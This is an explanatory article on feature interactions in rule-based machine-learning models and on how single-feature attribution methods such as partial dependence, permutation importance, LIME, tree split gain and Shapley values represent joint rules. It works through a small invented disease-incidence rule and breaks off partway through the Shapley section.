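# Feature interactions in rule-based models and the limits of single-feature attribution

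## Rules, joint conditions and interactions

A rule-based model is a machine-learning model that makes predictions with IF-THEN statements, called rules. Its inputs are features, the recorded properties of a case, such as a patient's age or the amount of travel in a province. A condition is a test on one feature, such as "age is above 50" or "mobility is low". The IF part of a rule contains one condition or several joined by AND, and the rule applies to a case only if all of its conditions are true. A joint rule has conditions on two or more features, so no single feature is enough to make it apply.

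Some published models consist of a single joint rule. Wang, Rampa and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Patient Mortality Prediction with Multi-value Rule Sets*, used 9,451 records of stem-cell transplant patients in US hospitals, each with 368 features. Their model predicts death in hospital if a mortality grade that hospitals already use is "extreme" AND the patient's procedure category is one of ten. Otherwise it predicts survival. On held-out patients it reached an F1 score of 0.54, against 0.50 for the mortality grade alone (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed deaths and false alarms). The gap is small, and with 2.9% of patients dying, the test data probably included only about 55 deaths. Still, the procedure condition seems to help. Because the rule requires both conditions, the procedure category affects the prediction only for patients whose grade is extreme.

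### Four kinds of rule-based model

Rule-based models differ mainly in how they handle cases that match several rules or none. The example rules in this table are invented.

| Kind | How it reaches a prediction | Short example |
|---|---|---|
| Rule set | The rules have no order; a default covers cases that no rule matches | IF age > 50 AND blood pressure > 140 THEN high risk. Default: low risk |
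| Decision list | The first rule that applies, counting from the top, decides | IF age ≤ 50 THEN low risk; ELSE IF blood pressure > 140 THEN high risk; ELSE low risk |
| Decision tree | Each case passes through branching tests to one end point, a leaf | The path "age > 50, then blood pressure > 140" ends in high risk |
| Ensemble | Many trees, sets or lists predict separately, and the model combines their results | One of three trees has the rule IF smoker AND age > 60 THEN high risk; the majority of the three decides |

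A rule set needs a policy for inputs that match more than one rule. In the rule sets of Wang and colleagues, one matching rule is enough for a positive prediction. *RCProb* (2026), which extracts rules from tree ensembles, attaches class probabilities to each rule. One of its two modes adds up the probabilities of all matching rules and rescales the total, and the other uses the first matching rule, as in a decision list.

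Lists and single trees avoid the problem. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) defines a list as ending in a rule with an empty IF part, so every case gets a prediction. The same work defines an ensemble's prediction as the class that more than half of its members choose. In a tree, each path from the top to a leaf is a rule, and every case follows exactly one path. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) can therefore treat trees, and forests of trees, as rule sets whose default never applies.

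The same function can be written using different rules. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) gives two versions of a classifier that returns "positive" whenever x₁ or x₂ is true. The decision list is IF x₁ THEN positive; ELSE IF x₂ THEN positive; ELSE negative. The decision set keeps the two positive rules, without their order, and replaces the default with an explicit rule, IF NOT x₁ AND NOT x₂ THEN negative. The two versions agree on every case, but only the set contains a joint rule. Counting conditions in the printed rules is therefore a poor test of whether two features act jointly, and it is better to test the model's outputs.

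### One score per feature

Explanations of predictions often list features with one number each. Suppose a model puts a patient's risk at 0.7 when the average patient's is 0.3. An explanation might credit 0.3 of the difference to age and 0.1 to blood pressure. This format, called single-feature attribution, gives each feature one score and doesn't score combinations of features. Some methods produce such scores for one prediction, and others for the model as a whole.

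If the model raised the risk only because the patient was both old and hypertensive, the 0.4 belongs to the combination. The format has no row for combinations, so the method has to divide the 0.4 between age and blood pressure. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, points out that as a result, two features with similar scores may play entirely different roles in the model.

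Features with similar attribution scores often act in different ways. Oh took fitted models for real tabular data and classified each feature in each prediction by how it acted, such as the same way alone as in context or only in combination with other features. Among pairs of features whose attribution scores had the same sign and were within 10% of each other, 45–57% fell into different classes. These percentages are rough because Oh devised the classes, and the assignments to them depend on a threshold for the smallest effect worth counting.

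### The running example

The following invented model is small enough to calculate by hand. It predicts whether the incidence of a disease will fall in a province. It outputs 1 (incidence will fall) if recent severity is high AND mobility is low, and 0 otherwise. Only the setting comes from a COVID-19 model that Andrienko, Andrienko and Kathirgamanathan (2026) examined in *Interactive Visual Exploration of Rule-Based Model Logic*.

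The variable s is 1 when recent severity is high and 0 otherwise. The variable m is 1 when mobility is low, meaning little travel, and 0 otherwise. The output is f(s, m). Severity is high in 20% of cases and mobility is low in 50%. The two are independent, so the share of cases with each combination is the product of the two individual shares.

| Recent severity | Mobility | s | m | Share of cases | Output f(s, m) |
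|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 1 | 1 | 10% | 1 |
| High | Not low | 1 | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| Not high | Low | 0 | 1 | 40% | 0 |
| Not high | Not low | 0 | 0 | 40% | 0 |

The average output is 0.1.

### The interaction contrast

How much does low mobility change the prediction? When severity is high, it changes the output from 0 to 1, an effect of 1. When severity is not high, it changes nothing. The difference between these two effects is the interaction contrast:

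f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

For the running example, this is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. Starting from severity instead of mobility gives the same number because the formula is symmetric in the two features.

Now take any model that adds up separate effects, f(s, m) = g(s) + h(m). Its contrast is

[g(1) + h(1)] − [g(1) + h(0)] − [g(0) + h(1)] + [g(0) + h(0)] = 0

because each term appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The converse also holds for two yes/no features: if the contrast is 0, the output is a sum of separate effects. So the contrast is exactly what stands between a model and an additive description of it, and "interaction" means the part of the output that no such sum can reproduce.

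Epidemiologists have long applied this quantity to disease risks. Hu, Lin and colleagues call a positive value synergy and a negative value antagonism in *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* (2024). For features with many values, one can pick two values of each and apply the same formula to the four corner points, as *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) illustrates. The features interact if any choice of corners gives a non-zero result. Any other features in the model stay fixed during the calculation, and the result may depend on the values at which they are fixed.

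Whether there is an interaction also depends on the scale of the output. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* gives an example in which a treatment raises an outcome from 5 to 10 in one group and from 15 to 20 in another. Measured as a difference, the effect is 5 in both groups, so there is no interaction. Measured as a ratio, the outcome doubles in one group and grows by a third in the other, so there is an interaction. The contrast above uses differences. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives a ratio version, f(1,1) × f(0,0) divided by f(1,0) × f(0,1), which is undefined for the running example because it equals 0/0. Similarly, a classifier that can report either a probability or its log-odds may be additive in one and not in the other.

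### AND, OR and exclusive-or

Besides AND, two conditions can combine through OR, which gives 1 if at least one holds, or through exclusive-or (XOR), which gives 1 if exactly one holds.

| s | m | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Contrast** | | **1** | **−1** | **−2** |

With AND, both conditions must hold. With OR, either condition is enough, so changing m does nothing when s = 1. With XOR, changing m from 0 to 1 raises the output when s = 0 and lowers it when s = 1.

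People tend to overlook the interaction in OR. The rules "IF s THEN 1" and "IF m THEN 1" define a function that is not a sum, even though they look like two separate effects and neither is a joint rule. A sum would give 2 when both conditions hold, but the output is 1.

Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, show how closely AND and OR are related. Let c be a centred version of XOR, equal to 1 when the two inputs differ and −1 when they match. Then

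AND = 0.25 + 0.5(s − 0.5) + 0.5(m − 0.5) − 0.25c

OR = 0.75 + 0.5(s − 0.5) + 0.5(m − 0.5) + 0.25c

The two functions have identical single-feature terms and differ only in the constant and the sign of the interaction term. If each condition holds half the time, independently of the other, someone who sees only how the average output changes with s and with m cannot tell whether both conditions are needed or either one is enough.

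### Main effects and higher orders

A main effect is the part of the output that depends on one feature alone, averaged over the others. In the running example, mobility is low in half of the high-severity cases, so their average output is 0.5. The overall average is 0.1, so high severity has a main effect of +0.4. The average output for low mobility is 0.2, which gives a main effect of +0.1. The same calculation for the other values splits every output into four parts: the overall average, the two main effects, and the interaction, which is whatever is left over.

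| Case | Average | Severity | Mobility | Interaction | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High severity, low mobility | 0.1 | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.4 | 1 |
| High severity, mobility not low | 0.1 | +0.4 | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Severity not high, low mobility | 0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Severity not high, mobility not low | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0 |

Applying the contrast to the interaction column gives 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1, as expected. The interaction is non-zero even in the last row, where neither condition holds, because the average and main effects there add up to −0.1, and an interaction of 0.1 is needed to bring the total to 0.

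These parts, unlike the contrast, depend on how common each case is. If severity were high in half of all cases instead of a fifth, the +0.4 for high severity would shrink to +0.25 and the +0.1 for low mobility would grow to +0.25, even though the rule is the same. Lengerich and colleagues conclude that such effects are meaningful only with a stated data distribution.

"Main effect" has a second, incompatible use. Boulesteix, Janitza and colleagues (2014), in *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature*, discuss correctly assessing a fetus's health, which requires a good ultrasound machine and staff trained to use it. They write that the machine has no main effect because it is useless without trained staff. Here "main effect" means the effect of one feature when the other is set to 0, as in a regression with a product term. Neither feature of the running example has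 a main effect in this sense, since f(s, m) is s × m, although both have one in the averaged sense.

The order of an interaction is the number of features it involves. A rule with three conditions, f = a × b × c, has an interaction of order three because the contrast of a and b depends on c. The contrast is 1 when c = 1 and 0 when c = 0. More generally, *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) defines a group of features as interacting if the function cannot be written as a sum of parts that each leave out one member of the group. The number of candidate groups grows quickly with order. The 368 features of the hospital data allow 67,528 pairs and more than 8 million triples.

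### In the model, in the world, or merely correlated

Anyone with access to a model can query it to test whether two features interact in it. The model may show an interaction that is absent from the process that produced the data, or miss one that is present. For example, a model that only adds up single-feature effects has a contrast of 0 however strongly the real causes combine.

A flexible model can also learn interactions that are absent from the process that generated the data. Oh fitted random forests, which are ensembles of trees grown on random samples of the data, to noisy data from the purely additive formula x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ − x₄. Every pair of features had an interaction score of 0 on the formula itself. On the fitted forests, an exact calculation for tree models gave pair scores of up to about 0.05 standard deviations of the output. These interactions were small, but they came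 entirely from the fitting. Boulesteix and colleagues argue that this is to be expected, because a tree without interactions would have to make the same second split, with the same effect, in both of its branches, and random variation in a finite sample almost always prevents this.

Even an interaction that is really in the data may not describe a mechanism. The same letter notes that in genetics, a statistical interaction between two gene variants is a pattern across a population, while a biological interaction consists of molecules interacting within an individual, and the two do not correspond one-to-one.

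Correlation differs from interaction because it concerns how the features vary with each other, regardless of the outcome. Boulesteix and colleagues add clean floors to their hospital example. Trained staff and clean floors tend to occur together because both reflect a hospital's standards, but clean floors do not change how training affects diagnosis. In the running example, severity and mobility are independent, yet the contrast is 1. If we replace the rule with the sum 0.5s + 0.5m and make mobility low mostly where severity is high, the features are strongly correlated but the contrast is 0.

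## How joint effects arise in rule lists, trees and ensembles

### Rules as products

Writing rules as arithmetic shows where an interaction contrast comes from. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008) gives each condition the value 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and multiplies the values. One of its example rules requires a person to be at least 18 but under 34, to be single or living unmarried with a partner, and to rent their home. The product is 1 only if all three conditions hold, so multiplication acts as a logical AND.

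Subtracting a variable from 1 expresses NOT. If m is 1 when mobility is low and 0 otherwise, then 1 − m is 1 when mobility is not low. If s is likewise 1 when severity is high, the rule "severity is high AND mobility is not low" becomes s(1 − m), which equals s − sm.

Multiplying out all the rules turns a model into a sum of a constant, single conditions, pairs of conditions and larger products. With two conditions, the result is always

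f(s, m) = f(0,0) + [f(1,0) − f(0,0)]s + [f(0,1) − f(0,0)]m + C·sm

where C is the interaction contrast. In other words, the contrast is the coefficient of the pair term after all the rules have contributed to it. The running example is just sm, so its contrast is 1. A product only counts as an interaction if its conditions concern different features. "Age > 50" times "age ≤ 60" is still a function of age alone.

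### A list with one feature per rule

In the decision list IF severity is high THEN 1; ELSE IF mobility is low THEN 1; ELSE 0, each rule as written names at most one feature. But the second rule applies only if the first does not, so its full condition is that severity is not high and mobility is low.

| Printed rule | Cases it decides | As a product | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| IF s THEN 1 | s | s | 1 |
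| ELSE IF m THEN 1 | NOT s AND m | (1 − s)m | 1 |
| ELSE 0 | NOT s AND NOT m | (1 − s)(1 − m) | 0 |

Adding the products with output 1 gives s + (1 − s)m = s + m − sm. This is the OR function, whose contrast is −1, even though no printed rule combines the two features.

More generally, if the three lines return v₁, v₂ and v₃, the contrast is v₃ − v₂, which is 0 only if the second rule and the default return the same value. So any list of this form has an interaction unless its second rule is redundant.

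Longer lists can produce higher-order interactions. A third rule with condition t applies when (1 − s)(1 − m)t = 1, and this product expands to t − st − mt + smt. The tenth rule in a list applies only if none of the first nine do, so reading it on its own can be misleading.

### A tree that tests both features on every path

Trees can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose a tree splits on severity and then, in both branches, on mobility. It predicts a number, and its four leaves return 0 if neither condition holds, 1 if exactly one holds, and 2 if both hold. Every path tests both features, so all four rules are joint rules. The model is

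0·(1 − s)(1 − m) + 1·(1 − s)m + 1·s(1 − m) + 2·sm = s + m

The pair terms −1, −1 and +2 add up to 0, so the contrast is 0 and the tree is the sum of two separate effects.

A tree has no shorter way to express this sum, because each case ends in exactly one leaf and each combination of conditions needs its own. For a sum of ten yes/no features with equal effects, every path must test all ten, which takes 1,024 leaves. The tree then yields 1,024 rules with ten conditions each, even though the features don't interact. In fitted trees, however, the leaf values rarely cancel exactly. If the last leaf returned 1.9 instead of 2, the contrast would be −0.1 instead of 0.

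### Weighted rules, votes and thresholds

A rule ensemble adds up the weights of the rules that apply, so rules on the same features can reinforce or cancel each other. For example, if the joint rules "s AND m" and "s AND NOT m" both have weight 0.5, their sum is 0.5sm + 0.5s(1 − m) = 0.5s, which doesn't depend on mobility. If the second weight is −0.5 instead, the sum is sm − 0.5s, and the contrast is 1.

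Friedman and Popescu conclude that an additive ensemble can represent an interaction only if some of its rules contain all the features involved, but that the presence of such rules does not prove that the interaction exists. They therefore look for interactions in the output of the whole model, using a measure now known as the H-statistic.

Voting can create interactions even if no member of an ensemble has one. Suppose three trees each make a single split, on s, on m and on a third condition t. Their average, (s + m + t)/3, is additive. Their majority vote is

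sm + st + mt − 2smt

When t = 0, the vote is 1 only if both s and m hold, and their contrast is 1. When t = 1, either one is enough, and the contrast is −1. The interaction comes from the threshold of two votes out of three. Some boosting methods, which build trees one after another to correct earlier errors, also apply a threshold. AdaBoost, for example, adds up its trees' outputs and uses only the sign of the total.

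### The scale of the output

Many classifiers add up effects on the log-odds scale and then convert the total to a probability p, where the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)). For example, a hypothetical model has log-odds of −4 + 3s + 3m and predicts class 1 if p is above 0.5.

| s | m | Log-odds | Probability | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 0.018 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.269 | 0 |
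| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.269 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.881 | 1 |
| **Contrast** | | **0** | **0.36** | **1** |

The same model is additive in log-odds, has a moderate interaction in probability, and is a pure AND rule in its predicted classes. Probability is an S-shaped function of log-odds, so equal steps in log-odds give unequal steps in probability. Low mobility always adds 3 to the log-odds, which raises the probability by 0.25 when severity is not high and by 0.61 when it is.

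Research on genetic risk often uses the log-odds scale. On this scale, two gene variants that each multiply the odds of disease by 1.5 do not interact if together they multiply the odds by 2.25 (Wright, Ziegler and König, 2016, *Do little interactions get lost in dark random forests?*).

### Several ways to split one function

Fixing the scale fixes the contrast, but it does not fix the single-feature effects. Lengerich and colleagues show that a model with a product term has endlessly many equivalent forms. For the running example, any numbers α and β satisfy

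sm = −αβ + βs + αm + (s − α)(m − β)

With α = β = 0, there are no single-feature terms. With α = β = 1, the formula becomes −1 + s + m + (1 − s)(1 − m). Each feature has an effect of 1, and the interaction term is a rule that applies when neither condition holds. Setting α = 0.2 and β = 0.5, the shares of cases in which the conditions hold, gives coefficients of 0.5 for severity and 0.2 for mobility. All three versions make identical predictions.

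To choose one version, Lengerich and colleagues require every row and column of the interaction table to average 0, weighted by how common each case is. Their procedure, called purification, moves any other average into the single-feature effects. For the running example, it works as follows:

1. The table starts with 1 for high severity and low mobility, and 0 elsewhere.
2. The high-severity row averages 0.5. Moving this amount to the effect of high severity leaves 0.5 and −0.5 in that row.
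3. The low-mobility column now averages 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the other column averages −0.1. Moving these amounts to the mobility effect leaves 0.4 and −0.4 in the high-severity row, and −0.1 and 0.1 in the other row.
4. The severity effect averages 0.1, which moves to the constant.

The result is the same split that averaging over cases gave earlier. When features are dependent, the procedure may need several passes.

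The choice of version can change how people interpret a real model. Lengerich and colleagues trained boosted trees, each with up to two levels of splits, to predict house prices in California. Before purification, the interaction between latitude and longitude implied that the most expensive real estate lay in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this oddity without changing the model's predictions.

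### Building rules one condition at a time

A learning algorithm has to find rules in data, and most tree learners do so one split at a time. Morgan (2002), in *Draft Announcement on Availability of the Enhanced Search Program*, recalls that he and John Sonquist proposed this approach in 1963. They argued that with more than 1,000 cases, analysts no longer had to assume that effects were additive or linear, as in regression. They could instead repeatedly split the cases in two to find the subgroups that best accounted for an outcome.

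Morgan and Sonquist's computer program, the Automatic Interaction Detector, appeared in a 1964 monograph. *History and Future of Binary Segmentation Programs* credits William Belson with an earlier version of the method, proposed in 1959 for use in marketing. In *Searching for Structure*, Sonquist, Baker and Morgan (1973) describe the program as a reproducible version of what researchers had long been doing with data, with a strategy stated in advance. Its name is slightly misleading, because a tree can split on two features that do not interact.

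Such algorithms are greedy, meaning that they choose the best split at each step without looking ahead. They often judge a split by how much it reduces the variance of the outcome within the resulting groups. In the running example, the variance starts at 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Splitting on severity reduces the average within-group variance to 0.05, while splitting on mobility reduces it only to 0.08, so the algorithm splits on severity first. Within the high-severity group, a split on mobility then separates the 1s from the 0s perfectly.

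Greedy search works here because each condition has a main effect that makes it worth splitting on. *Screening large-scale association study data* describes the same pattern in genetics, where a multiplicative interaction between gene variants leaves a detectable effect for each variant alone, but single-variant tests have no power when main effects are absent.

When the output is the XOR of two conditions, neither condition alone may help predict it. If each condition holds half the time, independently of the other, the average output is 0.5 whether or not severity is high, and the same is true for mobility. Splitting on either one first leaves the variance at 0.25, although splitting on one and then the other would separate the classes perfectly.

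This failure depends on how balanced the features are. Suppose severity is high in only 20% of cases. The average XOR output is then 0.8 when mobility is low and 0.2 when it is not, so a split on mobility reduces the variance to 0.16. A further split on severity reduces it to zero. Even with balanced features, a finite sample has small random imbalances, so an algorithm that keeps splitting may pick the right feature by luck.

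### Interactions in random forests

A random forest has many trees, so at least one is more likely to split on interacting features by chance. Wright and colleagues tested whether this is enough to reveal interactions. They distinguished capturing an interaction, which means ranking the features involved as important, from detecting it, which means identifying the pair as interacting.

Each simulated dataset had 1,000 cases and 100 SNPs, which are positions where people's DNA differs by a single letter. Two SNPs affected disease risk in one of five patterns. Another five SNPs had separate effects, and the remaining 93 had none. The patterns included "interaction only", in which neither of the two SNPs changes the risk without the other, and "no interaction", in which their effects add up in log-odds. In the "synergistic" pattern, the SNPs have separate effects and an extra joint effect in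 the same direction. Wright and colleagues varied the effect sizes, the frequencies of the variants, a forest setting and the importance measure, giving 800 scenarios. They ran each scenario 100 times, with 500 trees per forest.

The forests generally captured the interactions. One measure, Gini importance, adds up how much the splits on a feature improve class separation. With moderate effects and equally common variants, it ranked both interacting SNPs in the top seven in almost all runs. The five SNPs with separate effects filled most of the other top places.

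Detection was much worse. In the same setting, all three measures designed for pairs picked out the two SNPs more often under "no interaction" than under "interaction only". The reason is fairly clear for one measure, which shuffles the values of both SNPs and records the loss of accuracy. Shuffling destroys their separate effects as well as their joint effect. A measure that compares the joint loss with the sum of the two separate losses did best overall. When the interacting SNPs had stronger effects, its detection rate was high under "interaction only" and low under "no interaction".

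Lengerich and colleagues read these results more favourably. They point out that even the "interaction only" pattern has main effects once purified, just as sm does. The purified interaction is equally strong in the four patterns that have one, but the main effects are three times as large in "synergistic" as in "interaction only". On this reading, forests can recover interactions but are biased towards those between features with strong main effects.

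The factor of three assumes that each variant is either present or absent, with equal probability. Wright and colleagues instead used 0, 1 or 2 copies of each variant, with a frequency of 20% or 40% per copy for the interacting SNPs. With these values, the ratios are 3.5 and 2.25, so the objection also holds for the data they simulated. But the objection does not justify the pair measures, which gave high scores to pairs that did not interact.

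### How RuleFit builds its rules

RuleFit, the method that Friedman and Popescu introduced, first collects a large number of candidate rules and then decides which ones to keep:

1. It grows hundreds of trees, each on a random part of the data. The number of leaves varies at random. A tree with two leaves gives only single-condition rules, while a tree with L leaves can give rules with up to L − 1 conditions.
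2. It turns every node except the top one into a rule, including nodes in the middle of the tree. A tree with t leaves gives 2(t − 1) rules, so 500 trees with six leaves each give 5,000.
3. It fits a linear model to the rules by minimising the prediction error plus λ times the sum of the absolute weights. This penalty, known as the lasso, typically sets 80–90% of the weights to exactly 0.

The linear model also includes the original features, because sums of many straight-line effects are among the hardest functions to approximate with rules. On 100 simulated regression problems, a version with only rules was slightly more accurate on average than the tree ensembles Friedman and Popescu compared it with.

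The lasso can only choose among the rules it receives. If no tree splits on two features along the same path, RuleFit has no joint rule for them. RuleFit may also have to use a joint rule where a simpler one would do. Spadaccini, Fokkema and van de Wiel (2025), in *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data*, describe a path that tests conditions a, b and c in that order. RuleFit gets the rules a, ab and abc from this path. If only b matters, the closest available rule may be ab, unless another tree supplies b alone. Their method, RuleSHAP, forms all seven combinations of the three conditions and penalises longer rules more heavily.

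Selecting rules can make an ensemble much smaller. In *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025) predicted household income from survey answers with 500 boosted trees of depth six. This ensemble has 32,000 rules, counting one per leaf, and explained 55% of the variation in income on new data. Their method, which can shorten rules as well as discard them, explained 50% with only 10 rules, while a single small tree explained 28%. The 10 rules are much easier to read and predict almost as well, but they may not contain the same interactions as the full ensemble.

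### Scoring pairs before building rules

Instead of hoping that trees come across a useful pair, a learner can score pairs directly. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, does this in a method called IAIML. The score for features A and B and outcome y is

I(A, B; y) − I(A; y) − I(B; y)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the features reduces uncertainty about the outcome. In balanced XOR, each feature alone gives 0 bits of information and the two together give 1 bit, so the score is 1. In the running example, severity gives 0.27 bits, mobility gives 0.11 and the two together give 0.47, so the score is 0.09.

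A positive score does not prove that the contrast is non-zero. The additive tree with leaves 0, 1, 1 and 2 has zero contrast, but it scores 0.5 bits if the two conditions are independent and each holds half the time. The score is better used to choose pairs worth examining. However, it falls when two features carry the same information, so redundancy can hide a real joint effect.

IAIML divides each feature's values into four groups, scores pairs of features and selects the best pairs. The IAIML-R version includes the features from these pairs in a search for combinations of conditions. The IAIML-A version adds the product, sum, difference and absolute difference of each selected pair as new features. Both versions then fit a linear classifier with a limited number of components.

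Krishnamoorthy compared them with RuleFit, two boosted tree ensembles (XGBoost and LightGBM) and the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which adds up single-feature curves and selected pair effects. The table shows each model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random ranking would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Learner | Mean over 40 datasets | XOR, 10 features | Two pairs among 100 features | Mean number of components |
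|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 0.9188 | 0.949 | 0.956 | 3,273 |
| LightGBM | 0.9174 | 0.951 | 0.870 | 3,415 |
| XGBoost | 0.9168 | 0.952 | 0.881 | 1,708 |
| RuleFit | 0.9118 | 0.949 | 0.878 | 131 |
| IAIML-R | 0.9105 | 0.943 | 0.921 | 122 |
| IAIML-A | 0.9048 | 0.941 | 0.960 | 120 |

The greedy tree learners did well on XOR with 10 features and 10,000 cases, slightly better than either version of IAIML. They fell behind when the data had two interacting pairs among 100 features. This fits the idea that they depend partly on lucky first splits, which become less likely as the number of irrelevant features grows. Explicit scoring seems most useful in such data, although IAIML-A beat EBM by only 0.004 and IAIML-R did worse than EBM.

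When Krishnamoorthy chose pairs by the information in their individual features instead of by the pair score, the mean AUC of a fixed version of IAIML-A fell from 0.902 to 0.853. But on the 24 real datasets in the comparison, RuleFit and both versions of IAIML were within 0.0023 of each other on average, so there is little sign that hidden pairs are common in practice.

Scoring pairs does not help find patterns that exist only in larger groups of features. One synthetic dataset extended XOR to groups of three features, where knowing any two does not help predict the outcome. All six learners scored between 0.50 and 0.52 on it. Scoring triples could in principle find such a pattern, but there are far more triples than pairs.

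## What single-feature scores report for a joint rule

In the running example, severity is high in 20% of cases, mobility is low in 50%, and the output is 1 only if both conditions hold. An explanation with one score per feature reduces this rule to two numbers. The common methods calculate these numbers differently, and their results often differ on which feature matters more, or by how much.

### Partial dependence

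Partial dependence is the model's average output when one feature is fixed and the others keep their values from the data. Friedman introduced it in 2001 (Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken, *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, 2024). To calculate it for severity, we set severity to "high" in every row, leave mobility unchanged and average the outputs. This gives 0.5, and setting severity to "not high" gives 0. For mobility, the average rises from 0 to 0.2.

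Both averages are correct, but no case has an effect of 0.5 or 0.2, because changing a feature changes the output by either 1 or 0. The formula −0.1 + 0.5s + 0.2m has no interaction, yet its partial dependence curves are exactly the same as the rule's, even though it outputs 0.6 rather than 1 when both conditions hold.

Partial dependence can miss a joint effect completely. For the XOR of two binary features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, both curves are flat at 0.5, even though changing either feature alone always changes the output.

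### Permutation importance

Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among the rows and measures how much worse the predictions become. If the model originally predicted every row correctly, its error rate after shuffling is the share of predictions that changed.

Shuffling severity changes a prediction only if mobility is low and the row receives a different severity value, which has a probability of 0.5 × (2 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 16%. Shuffling mobility changes a prediction only if severity is high and the row receives a different mobility value, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. Shuffling both changes 18% of predictions, less than the 26% sum of the two separate scores.

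The missing 8 points come from counting the interaction twice. Of the output's variance of 0.09, the main effect of severity contributes 0.04, the main effect of mobility 0.01, and the interaction 0.04. Shuffling a feature disrupts its main effect and the interaction, and the share of changed predictions is twice the disrupted variance:

| Shuffled | Disrupted variance | Changed predictions |
|---|---|---|
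| Severity | 0.04 + 0.04 | 16% |
| Mobility | 0.01 + 0.04 | 10% |
| Both | 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.04 | 18% |

Permutation importance gives both features in an XOR rule a nonzero score. If each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, shuffling either one changes half of the predictions. Shuffling both also changes half, so all of the importance is joint, but neither feature's score shows this.

### Linear surrogates and LIME

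LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains one prediction by approximating the original model near that case with a simpler model, called a surrogate. It generates variations of the case, runs the original model on each, and fits a linear surrogate to the outputs, giving more weight to variations closer to the case. The surrogate's coefficients are the feature scores.

If the weights are removed and the variations are drawn in the same proportions as the data, the best linear fit to the running example is −0.1 + 0.5s + 0.2m, the same formula as before. It predicts 0.6 instead of 1 when both conditions hold. Its errors in the four cases equal the rule's interaction terms.

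Giving more weight to variations near the case improves the fit there but changes the scores. Suppose we explain the case in which both conditions hold, and each changed feature cuts a variation's weight to a tenth. The coefficients become 0.91 for severity and 0.71 for mobility, and the surrogate predicts 0.97 for the case. If the weights fall off more steeply, the surrogate approaches s + m − 1, with a coefficient of 1 for each feature. This formula matches the model for the case itself and when either feature changes alone, but when both change, it predicts −1 while the model outputs 0.

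So severity can look two and a half times as important as mobility, or equally important, depending on how LIME weights the variations. An additive model whose output was s + m − 1 would also get coefficients of 1 and 1.

### Importance from splits in a tree

For trees, software often calculates importance from the splits. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) describe two such measures for whole models in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*. Split count is the number of times a tree splits on a feature, and gain is the total reduction in error from those splits. A third measure, which they call the Saabas method, explains a single prediction by following the case down the tree and crediting each change in the average output to the feature used in that split.

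With a joint rule, all of these scores depend on the order of the splits, because the feature split on second receives the whole interaction. In the running example, splitting on severity first gives severity a gain of 0.04 and mobility a gain of 0.05. Splitting on mobility first gives mobility 0.01 and severity 0.08.

Lundberg and colleagues use two small trees to show how this can go wrong. Model A outputs a disease risk of 80 if a patient has both a fever and a cough, and 0 otherwise. Model B is the same except that a cough adds 10. All four combinations of symptoms are equally common. Model A splits on fever first and Model B on cough first, and both then split on the other feature in each branch. The table gives the resulting scores, with gain measured as the reduction in variance. The path and Shapley scores are for a patient with both symptoms.

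| Measure | Fever in A | Cough in A | Fever in B | Cough in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split count | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Gain | 400 | 800 | 800 | 625 |
| Path (Saabas) | 20 | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| Shapley value | 30 | 30 | 30 | 35 |

Cough matters more in Model B than in Model A, but the first three measures give it a lower score in Model B. Lundberg and colleagues call such measures inconsistent and argue that gain and split count are unreliable for comparing features. Shapley values avoid this problem by averaging each feature's effect over both orders of adding the two features.

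The researchers showed Model A to 34 online participants to check that the Shapley scores match people's intuitions. The average risk was 20 and the patient's risk was 80, and participants had to divide the difference of 60 between fever and cough. The most common answer was an equal split. This is weak evidence that the scores explain the model well, because the question assumed that the credit should be divided and didn't let participants assign all 60 points to the combination.

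### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. To apply it to a model, we treat a case's features as the members and reveal their values one at a time. At each step, we use background data to average the model's output over the features not yet revealed, and credit the change in this average to the feature just revealed. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all orders. SHAP is a family of methods for calculating these values for models.

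For the case in which severity is high and mobility is low, the calculation has four steps:

1. With neither feature known, the average output is 0.1. This is the base.
2. If we reveal severity first, the average rises to 0.5, so severity gets 0.4. Revealing mobility then raises the output to 1, so mobility gets 0.5.
3. If we reveal mobility first, the average rises to 0.2, so mobility gets 0.1. Severity then gets 0.8.
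4. Averaging the two orders gives 0.6 for severity and 0.3 for mobility. Together with the base, they add up to 1.

The averages in these steps are partial dependence values. As Spadaccini and colleagues note, a Shapley value is a weighted average of centred partial dependence functions, including those for groups of features. With two features, it equals the feature's main effect plus half of the interaction:

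| Case | Severity score | Mobility score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
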